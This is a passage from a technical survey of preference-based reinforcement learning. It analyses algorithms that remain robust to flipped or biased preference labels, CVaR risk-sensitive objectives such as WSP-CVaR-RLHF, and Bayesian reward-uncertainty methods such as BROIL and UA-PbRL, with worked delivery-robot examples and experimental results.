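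δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − D, 0),

where D is the fitted return of the preferred trip minus that of the other. If D is very negative, the label contradicts the fit, and a positive δ absorbs most of the contradiction. In the ordinary likelihood, the pull of a label on the fitted difference approaches 1 as the label becomes more surprising. In R³M it never exceeds λ.

The theorem covers one-step problems with a finite number of states, S, and actions, A. With s outliers among n comparisons, the mean squared error of the fitted differences is of order (s + SA)/n. For the error to vanish as n grows, the number of outliers must grow more slowly than n, which allows √n outliers but not a constant 5%. The mean is taken over the comparisons in the dataset, so it can be small even when the estimate for a rare feature is completely wrong.

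The theorem has a more serious problem as an argument for R³M. It sets the penalty to 1/n for a loss averaged over n labels, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. No label's pull exceeds 1, so every δ is zero and the method reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore shows that maximum likelihood can tolerate a few outliers, and the case for R³M depends on its experiments.

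Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots with three types of faulty judge, using ten random seeds per setting. R³M had a higher average return than the ordinary likelihood in all but one of 27 settings, though often by less than the variation between seeds. One type of judge reversed the clearest comparisons. When it reversed a quarter of them, R³M achieved only 21% of the return from training on the true reward on the Half-Cheetah robot, compared with 9% for the ordinary likelihood.

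They also applied R³M to two public datasets for language models without adding errors. It assigned a positive δ to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels. An AI judge agreed with these labels less often than with the rest, which suggests some are mistakes. But honest annotators also give surprising answers, so the percentages aren't error rates.

### Several judges with a shared bias

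Asking more people helps correct a doubtful answer only if they aren't wrong for the same reason. Suppose 100 people compare a lawn trip with the street trip. If they judge independently and without bias, about 12% will prefer the lawn, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Random mistakes would shift this figure, but the learner could correct for them if it knew their rate. If the camera angle hides the lawn, however, everyone sees a trip that is one step shorter, and about 73% prefer it. Another thousand answers would make the learner more certain of 73% without moving its estimate towards 12%.

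Shi, Liang and colleagues separate the two effects in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026). In each episode, M sources (annotators, experts or automated evaluators) label the same pair of trips, one from the learner's policy and one from a new run of a fixed reference policy. A source's error in an episode is the gap between its probability of preferring the learner's trip and the correct probability. Each source's errors over all K episodes must add up to no more than an imperfection budget ω. With the bad camera angle, every lawn comparison adds 0.61 to this total.

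When the transitions are known, their algorithm has regret of order

d√(K/M) + dω.

Extra sources shrink the first term, because the noise in independent labels averages out, but they leave the second term unchanged. With K = 10,000 and ω = 50, the two terms are equal at M = 4, so sources beyond the fourth bring little improvement.

No algorithm can avoid a loss of order ω. Shi and colleagues prove this with a choice between two options. One should beat the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2, but every source answers 50:50 about both. These answers stay within the budget, and a learner can't tell from any number of them which option is better. If it guesses, it picks the worse one half of the time and loses about ω/2 in total.

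The defence again gives less weight to uncertain comparisons. Shi and colleagues show that an optimistic learner that weights all labels equally and ignores the bias can have regret of order ω√K. With the numbers above, ω√K is 5,000, while √K + ω is 150. If the transitions are unknown, the bound has another term that doesn't shrink with M, because having several people watch the same trip doesn't provide more data on how often collisions happen.

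The paper's guarantee is useful only if the bias is rare or fades, even though its motivation is "systematic, persistent mismatches" between sources. The budget has to hold for every sequence of policies the learner might run. A robot that always crossed the lawn would meet the bad camera angle every time, so ω would have to be about 0.61K, and the bound would be no better than K. The guarantee is also no better than K if the designer sets ω too low. A permanent shared blind spot requires different evidence, such as a second camera or an inspection of the lawn.

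Regret here measures the probability of beating the reference policy, which is even less sensitive to rare disasters than average return is. If the collision penalty rises from 10 points to 40, the yard's average return drops from 2.5 to 1, below the street's 2, but the yard still wins about 69% of comparisons with the street.

### Preferences that no single reward explains

Some answers conflict with any reward even though nobody has made a mistake. An operator might prefer the yard to the street because it is faster, the street to the lawn because it does no damage, and the lawn to the yard because nobody gets hurt. No three returns can reproduce this cycle. Preferences can also change from day to day. (Disagreement alone doesn't imply a cycle, and probabilistic reward models can represent some of it.)

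Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, replace the reward with the Borda score, which is the probability that an option beats an opponent drawn at random from all the options, including itself. Suppose the yard beats the street 60% of the time, the street beats the lawn 90%, and the lawn beats the yard 60%.

| Option | Against yard | Against street | Against lawn | Borda score |
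|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Street | 40% | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Lawn | 60% | 10% | 50% | 40% |

The street has the highest score, although most people prefer the yard. If the designer removes the lawn from the list, the yard wins. A Borda winner always exists, but it depends on which options the designer includes.

In this model the learner picks two options at every state it visits, sees which one the judge prefers, and moves to a next state that may depend on the pair. The preference probabilities may change arbitrarily between episodes, provided that they don't react to what the learner does. Regret compares the learner's Borda scores with those of the best single policy in hindsight. With A options at each state and known transitions, the algorithm's regret is of order

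(H³SA)^(1/3) · K^(2/3),

and Tsuchiya and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithms.

At each state, the algorithm picks a uniformly random pair with a small probability, and it estimates the scores from these comparisons alone. It then favours policies with good estimated scores, but changes policy gradually in case the preferences shift. Random pairs are necessary because an option's score depends on how it does against bad options as well as good ones. If the learner uses n episodes for random pairs, it loses about n in those episodes and about K/√n in the others through estimation error. Choosing n = K^(2/3) balances the two losses and gives the rate. Part of the dependence on H arises because an informative comparison can leave the learner in bad states for the rest of the episode.

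For K = 10,000, K^(2/3) is about 464, compared with 100 for √K. Halving the average regret takes eight times as many episodes, rather than four times as many. In return, the designer doesn't have to specify an error budget. But this model doesn't treat any label as wrong, so if the disgruntled operator supplies the preferences, the algorithm will learn to satisfy the operator. The results cover comparisons between options at a state, and the researchers leave adversarial comparisons of whole trips to future work.

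### Finding the number to plug in

| Method | Number to supply | If the number is wrong | Effect of errors on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected link | Flip probability q | Too low: underestimates large differences | Multiplies the √K term by 1/(1 − 2q) |
| Di and colleagues | Flip budget C | Too low: regret can be of order K | Adds dC/κ |
| Mandal and colleagues | Corrupted fraction ε | Too low: no guarantee | Adds a shortfall that more data doesn't remove |
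| Bukharin and colleagues | Penalty λ | Too high: same as plain likelihood | Adds s/n to the squared error |
| Shi and colleagues | Imperfection budget ω | Too low: regret can be of order K | Adds dω |
| Tsuchiya and colleagues | None for errors | Not applicable | Rate is K^(2/3) |

A designer can estimate q by planting comparisons with known answers. If 10 of 200 answers are wrong, the error rate is probably between about 2% and 8%. But an attacker who recognises the planted questions will answer them correctly, and questions about saved steps won't reveal a misunderstanding about lawns. A low measured error rate is therefore weak evidence that C or ω is small.

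It is safer to base C and ε on who has access to the labelling. If no annotator supplies more than 50 labels, C = 50 covers one annotator turning hostile, whatever that person's record so far. How the questions are divided among annotators also matters. If five people each label ten of the 50 lawn comparisons, instead of one person labelling them all, a single hostile annotator can move the lawn's estimated value only from −2 to about −1, and the robot stays off the grass.

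## Protecting a tail objective from flipped labels

The weights that protect an average-reward learner limit how far false labels can move the estimated reward. This limit matters more for a tail objective, which magnifies reward errors on bad trips.

### Why caution does not protect against false labels

Suppose 5% of trips end badly and the learner overrates those trips by 0.2. This error raises the estimated mean by only 0.01, but it raises the estimated CVaR at α = 0.05 by the full 0.2 if those trips are still rated lowest, because CVaR averages only the worst 5% of trips.

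| Level α | Change in the objective |
|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 |

Lowering α to make the robot more careful also makes it depend more on the labels for a few bad trips.

CVaR does protect against a different mistake, misestimated transition probabilities. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves that the CVaR of a trip's total cost equals its expected cost when an adversary alters the transition probabilities as harmfully as it can. The adversary may multiply the probabilities at every step, but the product of the multipliers along any trajectory can't exceed 1/α. At α = 0.1, it can make one accident ten times as likely, or each of two accidents on the same trip about three times as likely. An engineer who has underestimated the yard's collision rate therefore has a wide margin for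 error. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) adds to this protection by planning for the worst CVaR over a set of possible transition probabilities.

The theorem of Chow and colleagues covers an adversary who can change how often a collision happens, but not its cost. Someone who flips labels changes how bad the collision looks and leaves its frequency alone. In the earlier example, 25 false answers made a collision look as good as a street trip. The yard then seems to return either 3 or 2, and no reweighting of those returns gives less than the street's 2, so the street doesn't look better at any α.

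Flips can also make a harmless trip look disastrous. Suppose a dog barks at the robot on 50 of 1,000 street trips but does no harm. Judges who compare these trips with an ordinary street trip split about evenly. If an adversary reverses the 25 answers that favour the trips with barking, those trips lose all 50 comparisons, just as 50 collisions would. The street then appears to have as many disasters as the yard, and its other trips earn a point less than the yard's, so the yard looks better at every α above 0.05.

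### How WSP-CVaR-RLHF limits each flip

In September 2026, Ni and Lai published a preprint with an algorithm for this problem, WSP-CVaR-RLHF (weighted streamed-preference CVaR reinforcement learning with human feedback). It combines the weights that Di and colleagues developed for dueling bandits with the budget-tracking planner for static CVaR. Ni and Lai know of no earlier bound on cumulative regret for a risk-sensitive learner whose preference labels an adversary can flip.

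Every episode follows the same steps:

1. Fit the reward weights θ̂ to the past labels, with each comparison counted by its weight w.
2. Build the confidence set of all permitted θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_M ≤ β.
3. Choose a reward from this set, a starting budget and a policy together, so that the resulting CVaR is as high as possible.
4. Run the policy and record z, the difference in features between the trip and the fixed reference trajectory.
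5. Compute the uncertainty score u = ‖z‖_{M⁻¹} and set w = min(1, χ/u).
6. Receive the label, which the adversary may have flipped.
7. Add κ · w · z zᵀ to M.

Here u is the score and χ is the threshold (the previous section used u for the threshold). The adversary can flip at most C labels, as in the dueling setting. The learner gets one label per trip and can't request another.

Step 5 has to come before step 6 so that the weight doesn't depend on the label. If it did, as it does in trimming, the learner would tend to discount honest but surprising answers, and differences between trips would look larger than they are. When the weight is fixed first, an honest label's deviation from its expected value still averages zero after weighting, as the concentration inequality behind the confidence set requires.

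The radius β of the confidence set includes the bias and noise terms from the uncorrupted case, with the weights now inside M, and a term χC for the flips. As in the dueling setting, the weights limit the effect of a flip to χ when the label arrives. Later comparisons can only enlarge M, and a larger M reduces the effect of that flip.

### The weights in numbers

Suppose d = 2, κ = 0.2, K = 6,000, λ = 1, B = 1 and C = 20. Ni and Lai set

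χ = √G / (C√κ), where G = d log(1 + κK/(λd)).

This gives G ≈ 12.8 and χ ≈ 0.40. A comparison with u = 0.8 gets weight 0.5. The corruption term is about 8. Without weights, each flip could contribute up to 1/√λ = 1, for a total of up to 20. With δ = 0.05, the bias term is 1 and the noise term is at most about 9.7, so the radius is at most 18.7, compared with 30.7 without weights.

The low weights don't last long. If every comparison has the same z of length 1, the first gets weight 0.4, and the weight reaches 1 after about 40 comparisons. From then on, the algorithm gives new labels full weight, but the radius still includes the extra 8.

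A radius this large slows learning. Returns in this example lie within 1 of the reference, and the set extends β · u on either side of the estimate. It takes about 1,400 comparisons in one direction, or about 4,200 without weights, before β · u falls below 1. Until then, the learner can't be sure whether a trip is better or worse than the reference, even if the difference is as large as the model allows. If the feature is a collision, each of these comparisons involves a collision. An optimistic robot could keep treating collisions as possibly harmless after more than a thousand of them, so this kind of learning should take place in a simulator or an empty yard.

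The proof contains a tighter radius that the algorithm doesn't use. After 1,000 full-weight comparisons in one direction, M is about 200 in that direction and each past label has an influence of about 0.07. Twenty flips can then add at most 1.4, well below the χC = 8 that the algorithm uses. In every episode, the learner could replace χC with the sum of the C largest current influences, and the coverage proof would still hold. In the single-direction example, even an unweighted learner would then need only about 520 comparisons. The weights would still help with features that rarely appear, because M hardly grows in those directions.

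The formula for χ also works badly when the budget C is small. It sets χC to √(G/κ), about 8 here, whatever C is. If C = 1, χ is also about 8, no comparison loses weight, and the radius still grows by about 8 to allow for a single flip that can add at most 1. Capping χ at 1/√λ would avoid this.

### The regret bound and its proof

With known transitions and returns normalised so that B is a constant, Ni and Lai prove that with high probability the regret is at most of order

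(d/κ)·√(K/α) + dC/(κα),

up to logarithms and lower-order terms. If C = 0, the algorithm gives every comparison full weight, and the second term shrinks to d/(κα) + B/α.

The proof starts from coverage, meaning that the true weights stay inside the confidence set for the whole run. Under coverage, the optimism argument for average reward still applies, so each episode's regret is at most the amount by which the learner overestimates the value of its own policy.

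Let X be a trip's true return relative to the reference and Y its return under the optimistic reward. In the dual formula, CVaR(X) is a weighted mean with weights q that average 1 and never exceed 1/α. The same weights are allowed for Y, although they may not give its minimum, so

CVaR(Y) − CVaR(X) ≤ E[q · (Y − X)] ≤ E[q · W],

where W is the width of the range of returns that the confidence set allows for the trip. For the yard at α = 0.1, q is 10 for a collision and about 0.53 for a clean trip. The bound is therefore half the width for a collision plus half the width for a clean trip.

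The weights q come from the true returns, so flipped labels can't give a harmless trip a large weight by making it look bad. The barking dog example is also covered, because while the true reward stays in the set, the street's optimistic CVaR can't fall below its true CVaR, and the adversary can't make the robot avoid the street permanently.

Next, the proof sums q · W over all episodes. A martingale argument replaces the expected values with values from the trips the robot actually made, which loosens the bound by a factor of two and an added term of order B/α. The proof then splits the sum into episodes whose comparison kept its full weight and episodes whose comparison did not.

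For comparisons with full weight, W is at most 2βu, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives roughly

Σ q·W ≤ (2β/√κ) · √(Σ q) · √(Σ q·κu²).

Since q averages 1 in every episode, Σ q is close to K. In the other sum, q is at most 1/α, and the values of κu² add up to at most 2G by the inequality that limits how often a learner can encounter a poorly known direction. With β of order √(d/κ) and G of order d, the result is of order (d/κ)·√(K/α). Replacing q by its maximum in both sums would give a factor of (√K)/α in place of √(K/α), which is about three times as large at α = 0.1.

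For comparisons with reduced weight, the argument used for average reward bounds the sum of the widths at order dC/κ. There may be few of these comparisons, and all of them may involve bad trips, so the proof can't rely on q averaging out. It instead multiplies the bound by q's maximum, 1/α, which gives a total of order dC/(κα).

Counting how often a rare feature appears explains the different powers of α more directly. A feature that appears only on the worst fraction α of trips appears about αK times in K episodes, so the learner can estimate its weight to within about 1/√(αK). CVaR counts that error in full in every episode, so the regret over K episodes is about K/√(αK) = √(K/α). To overcome C flipped labels about the same feature, the learner needs a number of further labels proportional to C. Each takes about 1/α episodes to appear, and every episode in the meantime can add to the regret,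 so the flips can add regret proportional to C/α.

Ni and Lai prove no matching lower bound, but Di and colleagues' lower-bound proof for average reward suggests that the corruption term can't be much smaller. In their construction, one of d actions is better than the rest, and the adversary turns every answer about it into a coin flip until the budget runs out. The learner has to test most of the actions C times to find the better one. If the difference between actions shows up only in an outcome that occurs in a fraction α of episodes, each test takes 1/α times as many episodes. This argument is only a sketch, but it gives the same C/α.

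With a CVaR objective, it takes fewer flipped labels for the corruption term in the bound to match the ordinary term. For average reward, the two terms are equal at about C = √K flips, where K is the number of episodes. For CVaR, they are equal at about C = √(αK), the square root of the number of episodes in the tail. With 10,000 episodes and α = 0.1, that is about 32 flips instead of 100.

As with uncorrupted labels, the full formula is far too loose for runs of ordinary length. Using the numbers above, together with α = 0.2 and a 5% failure probability for each of the theorem's three events, it gives a regret bound of about 270,000 after 6,000 episodes, although the regret can't exceed 2BK = 12,000. Even with C = 0, the bound is about 87,000. With C held at 20, it drops below 2BK only after about 3.4 million episodes.

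### When the robot must also learn the transitions

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner keeps a second confidence set for them, as RA-PbRL does. In step 3 it also picks the most favourable transitions in that set. The regret bound gains a term of order

(H/α) · (SA + S√(AK)).

Ni and Lai explain the factor 1/α with a one-step example. The return is 0 with probability p ≤ α and 1 otherwise, so CVaR is 1 − p/α. If α and p are both 0.05, CVaR is 0. A learner that estimates p as 0.04 computes a CVaR of 0.2, so its error in CVaR is twenty times its error in p.

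The example shows how sensitive CVaR is to a given error in p, but it doesn't show that regret has to grow like 1/α, because the probabilities of rare events can be estimated with smaller absolute error. After n trips the error in p is about √(p/n), which is at most √(α/n), and dividing by α leaves 1/√(αn). The transition sets in the preprint don't use this, because their width depends on the number of visits and not on how rare the next state is.

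Results for learners that observe numerical rewards suggest a better bound is possible. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(SAK/α) and match it under a continuity assumption. Without the assumption, their upper bound is √(SAK)/α. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) claims a nearly optimal leading term without assuming continuity. A variance-aware version of the transition sets might bring the same improvement to learning from comparisons.

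### The experiments and what coverage tests

Ni and Lai tested the algorithm on a small simulated problem with H = 2, two reward features and α = 0.2. The learner picks one of nine controllers, and the transition probabilities then produce one of four outcomes. Some controllers are decoys that look attractive under an optimistic reward or optimistic transitions but have a worse true CVaR. The simulated judge follows the logistic model, and four attacks (greedy, random, truth-aware and misleading-target) flip its labels. The preprint adapts these attacks from Di and colleagues and doesn't define them.

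No established benchmark exists for this setting, so the researchers built two baselines. The unweighted robust version gives every comparison full weight and allows for flips with the term C/√λ. The nominal version assumes that all labels are uncorrupted. Both use the same planner and random numbers as the proposed method, so the ten trials per setting are paired. The table gives the range of mean regret over the four attacks, after 6,000 episodes with C = 20.

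| Transitions | Measure | WSP-CVaR-RLHF | Unweighted robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Final regret | 2,603–2,700 | 5,367–5,505 |
| Known | Regret per episode | 0.43–0.45 | 0.89–0.92 |
| Unknown | Final regret | 3,559–3,630 | 5,943–6,026 |
| Unknown | Regret per episode | 0.59–0.61 | 0.99–1.00 |

With known transitions, the weighted version had lower regret in all ten trials under every attack. Learning the transitions added between 890 and 977 to its regret, or about 0.15 per episode.

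The weights clearly help against this competitor, but part of the advantage comes from how the competitor allows for flips. The competitor uses the largest influence a label can have and never lowers it as data accumulate. An unweighted learner with the tighter radius described above would be a fairer comparison, particularly because there are only two features and the learner soon sees them many times.

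Average regret per episode is still large at the end of such a run, despite the long-run guarantee. Over 6,000 episodes, the weighted learner's policy was on average 0.43 to 0.45 worse in CVaR than the best controller, although there were only nine controllers to choose from. If total regret then grew in proportion to √K, the average would take about 600,000 episodes to fall to a tenth of that. The average doesn't show whether the learner was still losing 0.4 per episode at the end or had lost more at first and then settled on the best controller, so a designer who has to approve the final policy should evaluate it separately.

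Regret also varies by less than 4% between the four attacks when transitions are known. Twenty flips are only 0.33% of the labels, and their direct effect seems to be small. Most of the additional regret probably comes from the wider confidence set, which keeps the learner trying controllers that a set that assumes honest labels would already have excluded. The wider set adds this regret even when there is no attack.

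The nominal version can have lower regret than both robust versions, but it can lose coverage, the share of trials in which the true model stayed in the confidence set throughout. Both robust versions kept full coverage. With known transitions, the nominal version's coverage fell to 0.8 at C = 60 and to zero at C = 80, when the adversary could flip only 1.3% of the labels. With unknown transitions, it fell to 0.8 at C = 40 and to zero from C = 60 onwards.

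A learner can lose coverage and still do well, because a set that narrowly misses the true weights may still rank the controllers correctly. But the proof no longer applies, so the learner isn't guaranteed to return to a good controller that it has wrongly ruled out. Low regret in a benchmark shows that the attacks tested didn't cause this failure, while measuring coverage shows whether the proof's guarantee against it still applied.

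Testing coverage requires the true reward, so it works only in simulation. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true coverage as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence. A learner can also get full coverage with a set so wide that it excludes almost nothing, so reports of coverage should also give the width of the set or the regret.

### What the guarantee requires

As with average reward, the designer has to know an upper limit C on the number of flips, and the guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low. Guessing too high leaves the tuned radius unchanged but shrinks the threshold χ, so more comparisons lose weight. In the single-direction example, a label needs about 40 earlier labels to get full weight when C = 20, and about 6,000, the entire run, when C = 200.

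The slope bound κ must hold for every trip and every permitted reward. This requirement matters more for a tail objective because the worst trips tend to be far from the reference, where the link function is flattest and a single false label has the most effect. In the earlier example of 50 collision labels that all favour the street, the fitted difference with λ = 0.01 was −6.6, giving the yard an estimated CVaR at 0.1 of −0.8. One flip raises these figures to about −3.9 and 0.6, and 14 flips are enough to put the yard ahead of the street. The theorem's corruption term accounts for this effect through the factor 1/κ, which is 5 in the worked example but about 8,100 for a collision compared directly with a street trip.

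Rewards must be linear in known features. If a feature is missing, honestly given labels can conflict with the model on every trip where that feature matters. The number of conflicts can then grow with the length of the run and exceed any fixed budget C.

The planner has to solve step 3 exactly. Ni and Lai prove that a best combination of reward, budget and policy exists, but not that a computer can find it quickly. In their test with known transitions, they listed every policy and the extreme ways to weight its worst outcomes, then solved the remaining two-dimensional problem geometrically. This method isn't practical with hundreds of features. A planner that misses the optimum by ε in every episode can add εK to the regret, so the regret keeps its √K rate only if ε is about 1/√K or smaller.

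The theorem also assumes that nobody tampers with the record of what happened on each trip. If the robot learns its transitions from incident logs, an operator who can edit the logs can distort the CVaR estimate without flipping any labels. In the one-step example with α = p = 0.05, replacing half of the logged bad outcomes with good ones raises the estimated CVaR from 0 to 0.5, even though every label is honest and the reward estimate is correct.

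## Treating uncertainty about the reward as the risk

Ni and Lai's learner is cautious about unlucky outcomes but optimistic about the reward. In every episode, it plans for the most favourable reward in its confidence set. Other methods are cautious about the reward itself. They keep a probability distribution over possible rewards, which represents the uncertainty left after the comparisons, and apply CVaR to it. They then avoid behaviour that would be bad under some plausible reward, even if the outcome of that behaviour is certain.

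### Two routes with the same odds

Suppose the robot can also take a footpath behind the houses, where every trip has the same outcome. The learner is 95% sure that each footpath trip is worth 3 points, but it sees a 5% chance that the residents mind so much that each trip is worth −7. The yard, as before, returns 3 on 95% of trips and −7 on the rest, and the learner knows these rewards exactly.

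| Objective (α = 0.1) | Yard | Footpath | Street | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | Yard or footpath |
| CVaR over chance, average reward | −2 | 2.5 | 2 | Footpath |
| CVaR over rewards, average chance | 2.5 | −2 | 2 | Yard |
| CVaR over both together | −2 | −2 | 2 | Street |

Over 1,000 deliveries, the yard route produces about 50 collisions and a total return close to 2,500. The footpath's total is either 3,000 or −7,000, because a wrong guess about the residents would be repeated on every trip. An operator who is accountable for the yearly total should worry more about the footpath, while one who is accountable for each collision should worry more about the yard. Asking the residents would resolve the uncertainty about the footpath, but asking questions would not reduce collisions in the yard.

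The last row of the table combines the two risks. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, recommend this for learning from a fixed dataset, although they model uncertainty about transitions rather than rewards. Their algorithm trains several transition models and applies a risk measure to outcomes drawn from all of them. In a simple Gaussian case, they prove that the variances add. If chance contributes a standard deviation of 3 and disagreement between the models contributes 4, the total is 5, and CVaR at 0.1 is about 8.8 below the mean. Swapping the 3 and the 4 gives the same result. They see this as a strength because a policy should avoid a bad outcome whatever its cause, and one mechanism is simpler than two. That is reasonable when nobody can collect more data, but a designer deciding whether to pay for more comparisons needs to measure the two risks separately.

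### The Bayesian origin

The idea of applying CVaR to a learned distribution over rewards goes back to Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their method, BROIL, starts from a posterior, the distribution over rewards that remains plausible after the learner has seen some demonstrations. It picks the policy π that maximises

λ · E[v(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[v(π, R)].

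Here R is a reward drawn from the posterior, v(π, R) is the policy's expected return under that reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between average and worst-case performance. (Their α is one minus ours, so 0.95 means the worst 5%.) The expected return averages over chance in the environment, as in the third row of the table. With known transitions and a finite number of states, the problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

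Randomising between actions can help under this objective, but not under static CVaR over chance. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. One route is worth 3 under the first and −7 under the second, and the other route is worth −7 under the first and 3 under the second. At α = 0.5 and λ = 0, each route scores −7, but tossing a coin before every trip to choose between them scores −2. The coin toss improves the worst-case long-run average, though half of the individual trips still go badly. In a test on machine maintenance, the most cautious BROIL policy also randomised, replacing parts only some of the time in two of the four states.

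The arbitrary zero point of a learned reward causes more trouble here than it did earlier because it can differ between plausible rewards. Suppose two rewards are equally likely, and the footpath is worth 1 more than the street under the first and 2 less under the second. At α = 0.5, relative to the street, the footpath scores −2 and the street 0. Now suppose every delivery is worth 10 points less under the first reward, which comparisons between completed deliveries could not reveal. The street's returns change from 2 and 2 to −8 and 2, and the footpath's from 3 and 0 to −7 and 0, so the footpath now has the higher CVaR. Brown and colleagues avoid this in one version of their method by subtracting the demonstrator's return under each reward. In their grid example, the version without the subtraction took a shortcut through an unfamiliar kind of cell, while the version with it avoided those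 cells when λ was small.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous states and to posteriors learned from preferences. The algorithm runs the current policy, scores the resulting trajectories under every sampled reward, finds the rewards under which the policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better under those.

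In one experiment, a simulated robot had to collect rubbish and avoid a grey border, with only three comparisons to learn from. The cautious policy collected an average of 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 1.6 for a policy trained on the posterior's mean reward and 2.6 for one trained on the most likely reward. The most likely reward gave a few points for being in the permitted area, so the robot trained on it tended to stay there. Many other plausible rewards gave no such points, so a policy that had to do well under all of them had to collect rubbish. The result is for the best value of λ, so it may somewhat overstate the method's advantage.

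A second experiment tested an area that none of the recorded trips had entered. The posterior's weight for that area ranged from −1 to 1. The cautious robot arm spent 1.7 steps per episode there, compared with 13.5 for an arm using the posterior mean, and spent slightly more time at its target. The method works best in situations like this, where the data contain no information about an area and the posterior reflects that. But Brown and colleagues warn that BROIL "does not guarantee safety", because it protects only against uncertainty that the posterior contains.

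### UA-PbRL: from scarce comparisons to a cautious policy

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses neural networks to apply the idea to a fixed set of comparisons. Its algorithm is UA-PbRL, short for uncertainty-aware preference-based reinforcement learning.

They start from the observation that some trajectories appear in far fewer comparisons than others. If one policy always drives the same way and another varies its driving, the first produces many near-identical trajectories and the second produces many different ones. Randomly drawn pairs then provide plenty of evidence about the first policy's trajectories but little about each of the second's. In one of their grid tasks, a tenth of the trajectory segments appeared in at most 3 comparisons, while the most common segment appeared in 1,277.

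Maximum likelihood alone would give an infinite reward to a trajectory that has won its only comparison. UA-PbRL prevents this with a Beta prior on the probability that a trajectory beats an average one. The prior's two parameters, a and b, act like counts of wins and losses. Starting from a = b = 1, three wins in four comparisons give a mean of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.18, while 300 wins in 400 give 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.02. In continuous tasks, a neural network predicts a and b for each trajectory.

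The algorithm then looks for the most probable rewards given the prior and the comparisons, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Let s = e^r be the strength of a trajectory with reward r, scaled so that an average trajectory has strength 1. The update replaces s with

[a/(s + 1) + Σ n_j⁺ · s_j/(s + s_j)] / [b/(s + 1) + Σ n_j⁻/(s + s_j)],

where n_j⁺ and n_j⁻ count its wins and losses against trajectory j. The prior has the same effect as a extra wins and b extra losses against an average opponent. With a = b = 1, a trajectory that beat an average opponent in its only comparison gets a strength of 2 instead of infinity.

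The remaining steps turn these estimates into a policy:

1. A reward network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the reward of each step. The algorithm samples step rewards, adds them up, applies the update K times, and trains the network to bring its samples closer to the updated totals.
2. A second network learns the distribution of future returns as a set of quantiles. For each recorded step, the distributional Bellman operator adds a sampled reward to a sampled value of what follows, and the network shifts its quantiles towards the result. A penalty lowers the value of actions that the dataset doesn't contain.
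3. The policy picks actions by the budget method for static CVaR, with the learned quantiles as its forecast of future returns.

Because the quantiles come from recorded transitions and sampled rewards, the CVaR in step 3 combines randomness in the transitions with uncertainty about the reward. It tends to understate the reward uncertainty because the Bellman step treats reward errors at different times as independent, so they partly cancel over a trip. If the reward at each of 100 steps is uncertain by 0.08 for the same underlying reason, the total is uncertain by 8, but the Bellman step gives 0.8 (ignoring discounting). BROIL avoids this by evaluating the whole policy under one reward function at a time.

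### What the theorem proves

Xu and colleagues prove one theorem, that the update converges to the MAP estimate from any starting point whenever a maximum exists. They prove nothing about whether the learned spread is the right size, how many comparisons the method needs, how good the final policy is, or what happens when labels are wrong.

The theorem is also awkward for the method, because it implies that all samples for a trajectory reach the same value if the update runs long enough. An appendix acknowledges this and explains that the samples differ because the method stops after K updates. It argues that the remaining differences carry information about the posterior's width, but the formula gives little reason to expect this. Making a, b and all the win and loss counts 100 times larger would make the true posterior ten times narrower, but every update would stay the same, so the samples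 would be just as far apart after K updates.

The training loss doesn't supply the missing information either. It is the squared gap between a sample and its updated value, which is smallest when the predicted spread is zero and the predicted mean equals the MAP estimate. The algorithm also learns the prior from the same comparisons it uses in the update. This counts every answer twice and makes the posterior too narrow, by a factor of about 1.4 when there are many answers.

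In practice, the network learned a wider spread where the authors wanted one. In the first grid task, the standard deviation of the reward was at most 0.003 along the well-covered safe route and mostly between 0.05 and 0.09 in the risky region. These values barely changed when the share of labels favouring the risky route rose from 60% to 80%. The theorem doesn't explain this pattern, but unfinished training or the variety of the risky trajectories could.

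The two versions of this work differ on what the spread should represent. The earlier workshop version, *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2024), attributes the uncertainty to people's diverse backgrounds, while the 2025 paper attributes it to scarce comparisons. The Beta prior fits the second account, because its standard deviation is only 0.02 when 1,000 people split evenly over a trajectory, even though they are about as divided as they can be.

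### What the experiments measure

The experiments cover three mazes, two simulated robots (Ant and Swimmer) and four datasets with real human labels for the Walker and HalfCheetah robots. The table gives the average return in the worst 10 of 100 test episodes, averaged over four training runs. The ensemble baseline trains five reward models and also uses a risk-averse policy.

| Task | Maximum likelihood | Risk-averse ensemble | UA-PbRL |
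|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | −60 | −60 | −17 |
| Maze 2 | 42 | 48 | 53 |
| Maze 3 | 23 | 19 | 49 |
| Ant | −3,092 | −2,592 | −2,215 |
| Swimmer | −4,513 | −3,792 | −3,498 |
| Walker, mixed-quality data | 223 | 407 | 659 |
| Walker, partly expert data | 270 | 601 | 932 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed-quality data | −438 | 96 | 177 |
| HalfCheetah, partly expert data | 134 | 152 | 184 |

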